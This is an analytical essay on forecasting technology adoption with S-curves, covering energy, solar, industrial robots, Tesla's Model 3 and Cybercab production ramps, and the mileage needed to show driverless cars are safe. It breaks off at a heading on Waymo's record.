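Fisher and Pry assumed that once a new technology had won a few percent of the market, it would go on to take all of it. Their model is therefore the logistic with the ceiling, K, set to 1, which avoids the hardest estimate in the last section by assuming its value. If f is the new technology's market share, a plot of the logarithm of f/(1 − f) against time should be a straight line, which a forecaster can extend.

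Most of the 17 examples in Fisher and Pry's 1971 paper, such as detergent replacing soap, were already far along by then, so they show only that the curve fits past data. Forecasts for the changes still in progress had mixed results. Oxygen furnaces did replace open-hearth furnaces in American steelmaking, as the model predicted, but more slowly. The model had predicted that the change would be nearly complete by the mid-1970s, yet open hearths still made a noticeable share of the steel in the early 1980s.

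An S-curve model forecast that synthetic rubber would reach about 90 percent of the rubber market in the mid-1980s, but natural rubber stopped losing market share in the 1970s, largely because radial tires need it. The model also forecast that plastics would be halfway to replacing metal in cars by 1981, but cars are still mostly metal.

In both failures, the new material spread to the uses it suited and then stopped. A market share of a few percent may show that a technology works for some uses, but it doesn't show that the remaining uses are similar.

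The most ambitious S-curve forecast covered the world's energy supply. In the late 1970s Cesare Marchetti and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, treated wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power as technologies competing for one market. Each fuel's share rose or fell along a logistic curve, except for one fuel at a time, which took the remaining share. The curves closely fit a century of past data. Extended forward, they showed coal falling to a few percent of world supply early in the twenty-first century, gas becoming the dominant fuel, and nuclear power climbing steeply.

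None of these predictions came true. Coal still supplies about a quarter of the world's primary energy, gas slightly less, and nuclear power about 4 percent. Coal's decline stalled after the oil price shocks of the 1970s, and China's industrial growth later relied largely on coal. Nuclear plants became slower and more expensive to build, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned many governments against nuclear power.

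The nuclear forecast was weak from the start because nuclear power was new and had almost no history to extrapolate. *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, another study from the same institute, therefore used an economic assessment to add nuclear power to its model. That approach is sensible, but it makes the forecast depend on predicted construction costs instead of a fitted curve.

The forecast failed even though the curve had closely fit a century of data. The shares' smooth path over that century depended on particular prices, policies and discoveries, none of which were in the equation.

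### Solar power

Solar power is the standard example of forecasts that went wrong by ignoring the S-curve. For years the International Energy Agency's main scenarios showed the world's solar capacity growing by roughly the same amount each year. Its 2010 outlook showed about 180 gigawatts installed by 2024. The world reached that level around the start of 2015 and had more than 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024. The agency describes its scenarios as what would follow from a given set of policies, not as predictions, but many readers used them as predictions.

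An S-curve would not have done much better than the straight line. Total capacity was roughly 15 gigawatts at the end of 2008, 70 at the end of 2011 and 180 at the end of 2014. With those figures, the three-point formula from the last section gives a ceiling of about 260 gigawatts, which the world passed in 2016. A logistic curve fitted in early 2015 would have underestimated 2024 capacity by a factor of about eight. Extending the exponential growth of 2011 to 2014 gives about 4,200 gigawatts for 2024, roughly double the actual figure.

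The exponential was the least bad of the three for solar but the worst for Waymo's California rides. Solar growth had slowed in the early 2010s partly because European governments cut their subsidies. But panels kept getting cheaper, which made them worth installing in more places, so the ceiling rose faster than installations could approach it.

### What forecasters expected of industrial robots

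Robots were the subject of many forecasts in the early 1980s. *Human Resource Implications of Robotics* (Hunt and Hunt, 1983), a study for the Upjohn Institute, collected the main American forecasts and added one of its own. US factories had about 7,000 robots at the end of 1982, and car plants were the biggest users. The proven uses were welding, painting and moving parts. One widely quoted prediction was that 1.5 million technicians would be looking after robots by 1990. The most optimistic industry forecast was for 150,000 robots, which would have meant ten technicians per robot.

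| Forecaster | US robots in use in 1990 | US robot sales in 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Engelberger, head of the robot maker Unimation | 150,000 | 40,000 |
| Donald Smith and Richard Wilson, survey of experts | 150,000 | 33,333 |
| Laura Conigliaro, investment analyst | 122,000 | 31,350 |
| Paul Aron, Daiwa Securities | 94,000–95,000 | 21,575 |
| Robot Institute of America, trade association | 75,000–100,000 | none given |
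| Hunt and Hunt | 50,000–100,000 | none given |

The actual number in use in 1990 was about 40,000. Every forecast was too high, including the low end of the most cautious range, and the highest were almost four times the actual number.

Smith and Wilson's figures came from a Delphi survey, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds to try to reach a consensus. Between 36 and 60 people took part. As many as 90 percent of them worked for companies that used robots, but that didn't help the forecasts much. Hunt and Hunt calculated the sales figure from the survey's answers on market value and prices.

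With only about 7,000 robots in use, forecasts depended far more on the growth rate than on the ceiling. Hunt and Hunt showed this by varying Engelberger's expected growth of 35 percent a year. Starting from 6,800 robots, growth of 30 percent gives 55,470 by 1990, and growth of 40 percent gives 100,354. To reach 40,000, growth had to average about 25 percent, which is still fast but gives only about half as many robots as 35 percent.

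Hunt and Hunt added up estimates for each use of robots in each industry to get their range, rather than deriving it from a growth rate. The first reason they gave for expecting less than their rivals did was that companies couldn't find engineers who knew how to install the machines. One firm that advertised for a graduate engineer with robotics experience got only one applicant who had any.

Cost was another obstacle. In a typical installation that loaded a machine tool, the robot accounted for $55,000 of the $125,000 total, and the rest went to items such as conveyors, grippers, controls and lost production during start-up. For a welding line with twelve robots, the robots made up 34 percent of the cost, so halving their price would have made the line only 17 percent cheaper. Buyers also wanted their money back within two or three years, and Hunt and Hunt expected small firms not to buy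 robots at all.

The forecasts were still too optimistic, and slow economic growth doesn't explain the error. The high forecast of 100,000 robots assumed economic growth of about 3.5 percent a year, and the low one assumed about 2 percent. Growth from 1983 to 1990 averaged around 4 percent, so under those assumptions the number of robots should have been near the top of the range.

A better explanation is that robots failed to spread to new kinds of work. General Motors planned to go from 302 robots in 1980 to 14,000 in 1990. Welding robots made up almost half of the 1980 total, but GM expected them to level off at 2,700. It planned to increase assembly robots from 17 to 5,000, with more than three quarters of those arriving after 1985. Hunt and Hunt noted that an assembly robot might have to put together 8 to 16 parts perfectly for 14 hours a day, and that nobody had yet shown such reliability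 in a factory. GM cut its robot orders sharply in the mid-1980s, and the American robot industry slumped.

The plan resembles Fisher and Pry's assumption. Robots had succeeded at the tasks that suited them, and forecasters assumed the next set of tasks would follow on schedule.

The sales forecasts for 1990 did eventually come true. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, reports that American factories installed almost 38,500 industrial robots in 2025. That was the third-highest total on record, so installations had fallen short of Engelberger's 40,000 a year in nearly every year up to then. Anyone who said in 1982 that robot use would follow an S-curve may well have been right about the shape but decades off on the date.

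### Three years ahead

Forecasting is easier once an industry is established and someone counts its output properly. The federation counts robot installations worldwide, and its annual reports usually forecast them three years ahead. Here is how five of those forecasts compare with the federation's first count for the year predicted.

| Year of forecast | Year forecast | Installations forecast | Installations counted | Error |
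|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2020 | 521,000 | 384,000 | 36% too high |
| 2018 | 2021 | 630,000 | 517,000 | 22% too high |
| 2019 | 2022 | 584,000 | 553,000 | 6% too high |
| 2021 | 2024 | 518,000 | 542,000 | 4% too low |
| 2022 | 2025 | 690,000 | just over 600,000 | about 15% too high |

The forecasts missed by about 17 percent on average. The two largest misses were overestimates made after years of very rapid growth, before the car and electronics industries cut back and the pandemic arrived. The only forecast that was too low was made in 2021, just after the pandemic had depressed sales. The forecasts seem to follow recent trends, which makes them least reliable when those trends change.

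Forecasts over shorter periods are more accurate. Inzonex's *State of Industrial Automation & Robotics 2026* (2026) quotes the federation's forecast of 575,000 installations for 2025. The actual count was more than 4 percent higher, even though the federation published the forecast when the year was almost three quarters over.

The federation's newest forecasts are for 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which would put 2028 at about 750,000 if growth is steady. A year earlier, it expected installations to pass 700,000 by 2028, according to I-Connect007's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years*. A strong 2025 seems to have raised the forecast, much as earlier booms did.

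Companies have been installing industrial robots since the early 1960s, and the number in use worldwide still shows no sign of levelling off. It grew by 10 percent in 2023, to 4,281,585, according to The Robot Report's *IFR World Robotics report says 4M robots are operating in factories globally* (2024). It grew by about 9 percent in each of the next two years and reached 5 million in 2025. At 9 percent a year, the total doubles every eight years.

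Annual robot installations fluctuate much more in individual countries than worldwide. In 2025 they rose by 20 percent in China, to 354,000, and fell by 19 percent in Japan. China now accounts for 59 percent of the world's installations, so the global curve largely reflects Chinese manufacturing investment. The behavior of American carmakers in the 1980s would have been a poor basis for forecasting world demand.

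### Which curve forecasts best?

Individual cases can mislead, but a few researchers have compared growth curves across many products at once. They usually test a curve by hindcasting, which means fitting it to only the early part of a data series and checking how well it predicts the rest.

In 1993, Peg Young compared forecasts from nine growth curves on a large collection of series. Which curve forecast best depended on features of the data, including whether the forecaster knew the upper limit, so Young proposed using those features to choose a curve before fitting anything. In 1995, Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam compared 17 curves on 25 series from telecommunications markets. The elaborate curves generally forecast no better than simple ones such as the logistic and the Gompertz. An extra parameter lets a curve fit past data more closely, but the forecaster has to estimate that parameter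 from the same few points.

*On a family of data-based transformed models useful in forecasting technological substitutions* tested the Fisher-Pry curve, the Gompertz and two others on real data, and objected to ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting them. Least squares treats each year's departure from the curve as independent of the last, but in real data a year above the curve tends to follow another year above it. If neighboring errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten annual observations estimate an average only about as precisely as three or four independent ones would. A forecaster who ignores this correlation will report a range that is too narrow.

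The most careful work on forecast errors concerns costs, not adoption. Farmer and Lafond (2016) complained that technology forecasts rarely come with error bars that anyone has checked, and set out to supply some. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a steady trend plus a random shock. The forecaster estimates the trend from m past yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. If the shocks are independent and have standard deviation s, the variance of the forecast error is

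s² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which add up year by year. The second comes from error in the estimated trend. The forecaster repeats that error every year, so this term grows with the square of the forecast horizon.

If yearly shocks are about 15 percent and forecasters have ten years of changes to learn from, the typical error is a factor of 1.5 in either direction five years ahead, 2 ten years ahead, and 3.2 twenty years ahead. When a forecast covers more years than the data behind it, most of the error comes from not knowing the trend. American robot forecasters were in this position in 1982, when they had a brief and disputed sales record and were forecasting eight years ahead.

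Farmer and Lafond then tested the theory on about fifty technologies by forecasting from each past date and pooling the errors. Once they allowed for shocks that persist from one year to the next, the errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as predicted. Their method assumes that costs fall with time. In 2018 Lafond, Farmer and others ran the same test on 51 products using learning curves, which assume that costs fall with cumulative output. Learning curves also worked reasonably well, and often gave much the same forecasts as the time-based method.

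These results are encouraging for forecasting the price of a battery or a sensor, but they apply less well to the number of robots in use. A steady cost trend can be extended without estimating a ceiling, and wrong ceiling estimates ruined the energy and solar curves.

### The products that left no curve

All these comparisons have survivorship bias. Fitting an S-curve requires a data series that rises, and products that flopped seldom produce one. Bass's eleven durables had all found buyers, the telephone markets in Meade and Islam's comparison had all grown, and the substitutions on Fisher and Pry's list were already well under way.

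Suppose 100 new products each win 3 percent of their markets, and 40 of them go on to take over. A collection of substitution curves will include only those 40, so a reader would conclude that a product at 3 percent is almost certain to take over, when the true chance was 40 percent. A better method of fitting the curves wouldn't fix this, because the other 60 products aren't in the data.

The same selection makes the curves look smoother and more precise than they could have looked at the time. A completed data series shows where growth leveled off, so a curve is easy to fit. The series also tends to start from the first recorded growth, which leaves out the product's early years, before takeoff.

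The Segway, a two-wheeled self-balancing scooter, is the kind of failure that a textbook on diffusion would not choose to illustrate a logistic curve. Its inventor, Dean Kamen, said in 2001 that the factory would be making 10,000 a week by the end of the following year. The company had sold only about 140,000 when it stopped production in 2020, which is fourteen weeks' output at the rate Kamen predicted. The machine worked as designed, but it cost about $5,000, and many cities restricted its use on sidewalks.

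In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) checked 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. Fewer than half had arrived by the end of the century. Accuracy varied widely across nine fields, so the overall rate is only a rough guide to any one technology.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), an older review, similarly found that fewer than half of the predictions Americans made in those years had come true or were coming true. Specific expertise made no difference to accuracy, which is consistent with how poorly the robot users did in Smith and Wilson's survey. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

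Neither review tested S-curves, and both depend on someone's judgment about what counts as fulfilled. They do suggest that forecasters should separately estimate whether a product will catch on at all. A forecaster might give a robot a 40 percent chance of catching on and expect 100,000 to be in use by some date if it does. Multiplying the two gives 40,000, which matches neither outcome. Publishing the chance and the curve separately would be more useful, because a supplier could then plan for both a large market and no market.

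## How does a factory ramp up, and is that an S-curve?

A factory's output usually follows an S-curve. It stays low while engineers fix the faults in a new line, climbs quickly once the worst faults are gone, and levels off at the line's capacity. Engineers choose that capacity, so they know roughly where the curve should flatten, which makes this part of a production ramp easier to forecast than it is for adoption. They are much worse at predicting when the rapid climb will start.

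### Speed, uptime and yield

Weekly output depends on four numbers:

output = line speed × scheduled hours × uptime × yield

Line speed is how many cars leave the line per hour while it is running. Uptime is the share of scheduled hours the line runs, and yield is the share of cars that are good enough to ship.

A hypothetical plant is designed to build 60 cars an hour for 80 hours a week. In its first months it builds 20 cars an hour, runs for 30 percent of the scheduled time, and has to scrap or rebuild half of what it makes, so it ships 240 cars a week. Later it runs at full speed with 90 percent uptime and a 97 percent yield, and ships about 4,190 a week. Speed, uptime and yield have each tripled at most, but together they have raised output about seventeenfold.

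The slowest station sets the line speed. If the body shop can handle 60 cars an hour, the paint shop 50 and the battery line 12, the plant builds 12 cars an hour, even if the body shop gets faster. Once engineers get the battery line up to 58, the paint shop limits the plant to 50. They may not have expected this, because the paint shop had never received more than 12 cars an hour. Tesla cautions in a footnote to the capacity figures in its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), a letter to shareholders, that "there may be limitations discovered as production rates approach capacity".

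When one station stops, it can also stop the rest of the line. If 50 stations each work 98 percent of the time, and no spare cars wait between them, the line runs only 36 percent of the time. If each station works 99 percent of the time, the line runs 61 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent it runs 95 percent of the time.

### Waiting for the last part

Parts shortages have the same effect on a larger scale, because a car needs all of its parts. Suppose a new model has 2,000 parts, and at the start each is missing 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. On average, 20 parts are missing at any moment. Suppose also that suppliers halve the shortages every four weeks, and that the line can build 5,000 cars a week, but only while every part is available.

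| Week | Parts missing, on average | Cars built per week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 8 | 5 | 33 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 410 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1,430 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 2,680 |
| 24 | 0.31 | 3,660 |
| 28 | 0.16 | 4,280 |
| 32 | 0.08 | 4,620 |

In the first eight weeks, the suppliers eliminate three quarters of the shortages, but the plant still builds almost nothing. They improve at the same pace over the next twelve weeks, and output goes from 33 cars a week to 2,680. After that, shortages keep halving, but output can rise only a little further.

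If each of n parts is missing a fraction q of the time, all of them are present (1 − q)^n of the time, which is close to exp(−nq) when q is small. If q shrinks by a constant percentage each period, exp(−nq) follows a Gompertz curve, which is a lopsided S. So a ramp can follow an S-curve even when suppliers improve at a constant rate.

Real plants lose less production to missing parts than this one does. They keep stocks of parts, and managers sometimes let a car go down the line without its seats and finish it in the parking lot. Shortages also tend to happen together, as when a port closes or a supplier goes bankrupt, which leaves more days with no parts missing. Still, the example shows why a plant manager can truthfully report that 1,995 of 2,000 parts are ready while the plant produces almost no cars.

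### What learning adds

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labor needed to build an airplane fell by about 20 percent each time cumulative output doubled. This is the original learning curve. In the form engineers often use now, the hours for the xth unit are

h(x) = h(1) × x^(−0.32)

because 2 to the power −0.32 is 0.8. If the first airplane takes 10,000 hours, the second takes 8,000, the fourth 6,400, the hundredth about 2,270 and the thousandth about 1,080.

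A learning curve is not an S-curve and doesn't produce one by itself. Suppose a plant has a fixed workforce and its output is limited only by labor. Its weekly output is then proportional to x^0.32, where x is the number of units built so far, which means that weekly output grows roughly as the square root of time. Growth is fastest at the beginning and never stops, so an S-curve's slow start and ceiling must come from something other than this kind of learning, such as missing parts and the capacity of the line.

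Learning helps explain how a plant gets through the early part of a ramp. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (2013), by the economists Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson, studied a year of production at a car assembly plant that had just launched a new model. Defects per car fell by roughly 70 percent in the first eight weeks and much more slowly after that.

We would expect the same pattern from Wright's rule. If defects also fall by 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative output, a 70 percent cut takes a 42-fold rise in that output. A plant that has built 100 cars would reach that cut by its 4,200th car and the next 70 percent cut by about its 177,000th.

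When the plant added a second shift, the new crew's defect rate started near the level the first shift had already reached, although the new workers had little experience. Levitt and colleagues concluded that most of the knowledge had been built into the plant's equipment and procedures. This finding is encouraging for a company that wants to copy a working line, but less useful to one that has changed both the equipment and the procedures.

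*Learning and process improvement during production ramp-up* (2001), by Christian Terwiesch and Roger Bohn, mathematically models a plant that can spend its hours building products to sell or running experiments that raise its yield. Experiments reduce output at first but increase it later. Early experiments are worth the most because every later unit benefits, but they take time from building the units that may sell for the highest prices. Running the line faster also lowers yield by causing more defects.

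Low output in the first months may therefore mean that the plant is in trouble, or that its managers are stopping the line to fix problems that would cost more later. An outsider who has only the production count can't tell which.

### Musk's version

Musk also wrote in his January 2026 post on S-curves that the speed of a production ramp is "inversely proportionate to how many new parts and steps there are", Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. He said almost everything in the Cybercab was new, so production would be agonizingly slow at first and eventually "insanely fast".

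Under this rule, the length of a ramp equals a constant times the number of new parts and steps. Musk gave neither the constant nor the number of parts and steps, so the rule doesn't predict a date or a rate. It could still be used to compare ramps. If the Cybercab had half as many new parts and steps as the Model 3, its ramp should take half as long.

However, it isn't obvious how to count them. The Cybercab uses a new process that Tesla calls "unboxed", according to InsideEVs' *Tesla’s Robot Dreams Hit Reality*. Workers build and test each section of the car separately, then join the sections at the end. Tesla representatives say the Cybercab needs a fifth to a tenth as many final-assembly stations as a Model Y (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla Cybercabs Are Facing An Unexpected Limitation That's Slowing Down Production*). We would therefore expect a quick ramp if we counted steps, but a slow one if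 we counted what is new. Unless Tesla decides how to count beforehand, the rule will fit either outcome.

The claim that ramp time is proportional to the number of parts is also doubtful. In the example with 2,000 parts, doubling the parts to 4,000 delays the whole curve by only four weeks, the time suppliers take to halve the shortages, so the plant reaches 2,680 cars a week in week 24 instead of week 20. The ramp takes twice as long only if problems have to be solved one after another, for instance because one team of engineers handles them all. That may well describe a new factory, but then the number of engineers matters as much as the number of parts.

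Musk's statement on Tesla's earnings call in April 2026 is easier to test because it gives a date for the steep part of the curve. He said that a product with a completely new supply chain always has a "stretched out S-curve", and that Cybercab production would be very slow before "going kind of exponential towards the end of the year". Quartz (2026) reports that he expected no material revenue from the Cybercab before 2027.

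### The Model 3

Tesla made much more specific promises about the Model 3, which are easy to check against its shareholder letters and production releases. Production began in July 2017, and Musk said that month that output would grow exponentially, to 100 cars in August, more than 1,500 in September and 20,000 in December. Tesla said in its August shareholder letter that it expected to build just over 1,500 cars that quarter and to reach 5,000 a week by the end of the year. It planned to reach 10,000 a week at some point in 2018.

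| Quarter | Model 3s built | Average per week | Multiple of the quarter before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2017 | 260 | 20 | |
| Q4 2017 | 2,425 | 187 | 9.3 |
| Q1 2018 | 9,766 | 751 | 4.0 |
| Q2 2018 | 28,578 | 2,198 | 2.9 |
| Q3 2018 | 53,239 | 4,095 | 1.9 |
| Q4 2018 | 61,394 | 4,723 | 1.2 |
| Q1 2019 | 62,950 | 4,842 | 1.0 |
| Q2 2019 | 72,531 | 5,579 | 1.2 |
| Q4 2019 | 86,958 | 6,689 | |

Musk was right about the shape of the ramp but badly wrong about the dates. Output grew slowly in absolute terms, then fast, then hardly at all for two quarters. In November 2017 Tesla postponed its target of 5,000 cars a week to late in the first quarter of 2018, and in January it postponed the target again, to the end of the second quarter. It built 5,031 in the last week of June, six months later than first planned.

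If production scale means sustained output, one good week isn't enough. Tesla first averaged 5,000 a week over a whole quarter in the second quarter of 2019, about a year and a half after the original date. At the end of that year, it was still well short of 10,000 a week.

The main cause of the early delay was a single bottleneck, which held back production however ready the rest of the car was. Tesla reported in November 2017 that the constraint was the line in Nevada that packaged battery cells into modules. Musk told analysts that a contractor had failed to deliver a working system for one of the line's four zones, and that Tesla had to rewrite the software from scratch.

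A logistic curve fitted to the early output would have been useless. The three-point formula from the second section, applied to the first three quarters, gives a ceiling of about 14,000 cars a quarter, but Tesla built twice that in the next quarter. A forecaster doesn't have to estimate a factory's ceiling from its output, though. Suppose someone had set it at 65,000 a quarter, or 5,000 a week, and used only the two latest quarters to calculate the growth rate and midpoint.

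| Quarter | Forecast in January 2018 | Forecast in April 2018 | Cars built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2018 | 17,700 | | 9,766 |
| Q2 2018 | 50,900 | 29,000 | 28,578 |
| Q3 2018 | 63,200 | 51,100 | 53,239 |
| Q4 2018 | 64,800 | 61,300 | 61,394 |

The January forecast is about 80 percent too high for each of the first two quarters, because it treats the jump from 260 cars to 2,425 as the normal pace of growth. The April forecast is off by at most 4 percent. So nine months into the ramp, an outsider with a target from Tesla's letters and two production figures could have forecast the rest of the year very well.

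Part of that success comes from hindsight, because in April 2018 Tesla still intended to reach 10,000 cars a week. With that as the ceiling, the same method forecasts 112,000 cars for the fourth quarter, 83 percent too many. A forecaster at the time had to judge which of Tesla's two numbers matched the capacity of the lines it had built.

The ceiling also rose. In June 2018 Tesla added an assembly line in a large tent outside its factory in Fremont, California, and that line produced about a fifth of the cars in the record week. By the end of 2019 output was a third above the 65,000 ceiling. A company that wants more cars can add a line, so how long a plateau lasts depends on what its managers decide.

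### The Cybercab

Tesla built its first Cybercab without a steering wheel in February 2026 and began continuous production in April, according to Electrek's *Tesla confirms Cybercab production has started despite delays in unsupervised driving* (2026). But Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) lists the Cybercab's status only as "Pilot Production", gives no capacity figure, and describes the car as "on schedule for volume production starting in 2026".

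Three months later, Tesla's July letter listed the Cybercab's status as "Production" and its capacity as more than 125,000 a year. The letter's outlook left the Cybercab out of the products due to start production in 2026, most likely because production had already started. But Tesla had promised *volume* production, and the letter neither announced it nor gave a new date.

In both letters, Tesla named battery packs as the limiting factor on its vehicle production as a whole, not the Cybercab specifically. This constraint resembles the Model 3's early trouble, and Tesla was raising its output of battery cells partly to support the Cybercab.

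It's hard to judge the Cybercab's ramp from the newest production figures, because Tesla doesn't publish a separate count for it. Tesla built 464,391 vehicles in the third quarter, of which 7,004 were neither Model 3s nor Model Ys (Tesla, 2026). If that group includes Cybercabs along with Cybertrucks, Tesla built fewer than 7,004 Cybercabs, which is less than 540 a week, or 22 percent of the stated capacity. Tesla built 2,425 Model 3s in that car's second quarter of production, so the Cybercab could be well ahead of the Model 3's ramp or well behind it.

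Tesla's Cybercab service started small. It began carrying passengers in Austin on September 3, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a Tencent article on the third-quarter results. By early November, Tesla had more than 300 Cybercabs in service there (新浪科技, *曝特斯拉得州工厂增设夜班提升产能*, 2026), a number the factory could build in a day at full capacity.

By then the factory was no longer limiting the Cybercab's rollout. Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, told the engineering channel Munro Live that production was "currently outpacing our deployments" and that Tesla didn't run the line every day. Tesla may also be expanding production. A drone pilot who regularly films the Texas factory reported in November that Tesla was adding a night shift, although Tesla hadn't confirmed it and the extra hours may be for the Model Y.

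Musk's forecast of exponential growth towards the end of the year therefore looks doubtful, because by November the line could build cars faster than Tesla could use them. But Musk attributed the slow start to new parts and steps. It is hard to tell how fast a line could run while it sits idle, and no one can be sure the forecast failed until Tesla reports its fourth-quarter production in January.

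Tesla's ambitions for the line are far larger. At the annual meeting on December 3, Musk gave a target of one Cybercab every ten seconds, according to *马斯克重磅表态* (肖, 2026). Running nonstop at that speed, the line would build 125,000 cars in about two weeks. Tesla also plans to end Cybertruck production in Texas by mid-2027 to make room for more Cybercabs, according to *Tesla to wind down Cybertruck production at Texas factory next year* (Revell, 2026).

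### Limits outside the factory

A ramp model can overestimate production when buyers are scarce, as the Cybertruck, Tesla's steel-bodied pickup, shows. Its line has an installed capacity of more than 125,000 a year. In 2025 Tesla built 53,900 vehicles other than the Model 3 and Model Y, a total that includes its two older luxury models. So the Cybertruck used at most 43 percent of its capacity, and probably much less. Even a forecast that described the line's bottlenecks perfectly could have predicted more than twice as many trucks as Tesla built.

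Weak demand isn't a general problem for Tesla. Musk said in October that orders for its vehicles were well ahead of what it could make (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla vehicle demand exceeding production*). The company was short of some cars but had more Cybercabs than it could put to work.

Cybercabs can't operate in a place until they are approved there and Tesla is satisfied that they are safe, and faster production doesn't speed up either step. When Tesla expanded its robotaxi service to Dallas and Houston in April, using its other models, management told investors that the limiting factor was "really rigorous validation", according to a call transcript from Equibles.

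Federal rules could impose a tighter limit. A car that doesn't meet every US safety standard needs an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Tesla says the Cybercab meets all the standards and therefore doesn't need one. But the regulator sent Tesla 21 requests for information about how it had certified the car, with answers due by October 30. If Tesla needed an exemption, the annual cap would equal little more than a week of production at installed capacity.

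Selling Cybercabs to private owners would give the factory another outlet. Tesla opened invitation-only orders at $29,990 in November, but Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports that Musk expected to sell only "a few" in December and more in 2027. Tesla's staff can move a stuck car remotely, but the software that would let an owner do so wasn't finished.

A forecast of cars in service should therefore start with whichever is slower, the rate at which the factory can build cars or the rate at which the company can deploy them. In its first nine weeks in Austin, Tesla added about 33 Cybercabs a week. The factory's installed capacity is about 2,400 a week, so one week of full production would supply more than a year of deployments at that pace.

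## How reliable must a driverless car be, and how long does that take?

A reliability threshold is the failure rate a machine must get below before regulators will permit a use, insurers will cover it or an operator can make money from it. Driverless cars face several thresholds, which differ widely. In Waymo's cities, a car has to go more than about 265,000 miles between injury crashes to be safer than the average human driver. An operator can probably make money even if the car needs help from a remote worker every hundred miles or so. Regulators often judge whether the car behaves properly in a given situation, such as meeting a school bus or a closed lane, without setting a number.

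Waymo's cars are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and seldom need help. But in November 2026 California barred them from its freeways because they kept driving into construction zones.

### What each threshold measures

Waymo's public safety page compares its cars with human drivers. Waymo estimates that human drivers on surface streets in its main cities are in 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 265,000 miles. A driverless car with a lower rate is safer than the average driver. But the rate is an average over all kinds of streets and situations, so a car could have a very low rate and still make one particular mistake repeatedly.

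Regulators look for that kind of mistake. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from NHTSA, the federal car-safety regulator. In May 2026 Waymo issued another recall because its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Neither recall depended on how the cars' overall crash rate compared with that of human drivers.

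California's new rules, approved in April 2026, work in a similar way. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and officials can use geofencing to keep the cars out of an area during an emergency, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*.

A car can also be safe but too dependent on people. Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote help 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, Hubbard reports. That is 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, or about four per 100 rides. If each stop takes five minutes of a worker's time at $30 an hour, remote help costs about 10 cents a ride.

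Cruise's workers intervened much more often, every 2.5 to five miles, the New York Times reported in November 2023. Waymo now drives about eight miles per ride in California, including miles without a passenger. Over that distance, at Cruise's rate and the same cost per intervention, help would add $4 to $8 to each ride. The two companies may count interventions differently, and many of Cruise's may have been brief. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that supervising a robotaxi becomes affordable somewhere between a few miles and a hundred miles per intervention.

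Waymo's rate of remote help per mile was the same in the third quarter as in the second, so the number of stops for help grows with the miles its cars drive. Staffing for average demand isn't enough, because many cars can need help at once. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, so many Waymos needed remote confirmation that some stalled in intersections while they waited.

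### How many miles would prove a car is safe?

Suppose a car fails at an average rate of F per mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The chance that it drives n miles without a failure is

(1 − F)^n ≈ exp(−nF)

When nF equals 3, that chance is about 5 percent. So if a car has driven n miles without failing, we can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below

3 / n

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to deaths. Traffic crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars kill people no more often, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

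That is the least a fleet would need, because it assumes no deaths. With one death, the same test takes about 435 million miles, and with two it takes nearly 580 million. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20 percent would require recording (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles. A safer fleet would need even more driving, since deaths would be rarer.

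*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) compares *Driving to Safety* with two other studies, whose estimates are of a similar size. Volvo estimated that it would take 5 billion miles to confirm a 50 percent improvement on human drivers, and Mobileye estimated 30 billion to confirm a 99.9 percent improvement. The 2020 paper objects that all three studies used a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are only a few crashes. This objection doesn't affect the 275 million figure, which comes from the exact probability of no failures.

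Injury rates are much easier to test than death rates because injuries are more common. Police recorded 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet could show that its rate is no higher by driving about 3.9 million miles without an injury.

The mileage that regulators require is far too low for either test. California requires 50,000 miles in each phase of testing for light vehicles (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). If a car drove 50,000 miles with no injury crashes, its true rate could still be 60 injury crashes per million miles, sixteen times the human rate in Waymo's cities. The requirement may catch cars that are obviously unready, but it can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver.

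Some engineers think that even driving the required number of test miles would prove too little. In a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman called the RAND paper dated and said that later work had explored the limits of such calculations. A respondent defended the paper's main conclusion, that test driving can't show with reasonable confidence that driverless cars are safer than human drivers. Both views can be right, because a fleet can pass a test of average deaths per mile and still have dangerous faults that don't show up in the average.

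### Waymo's record

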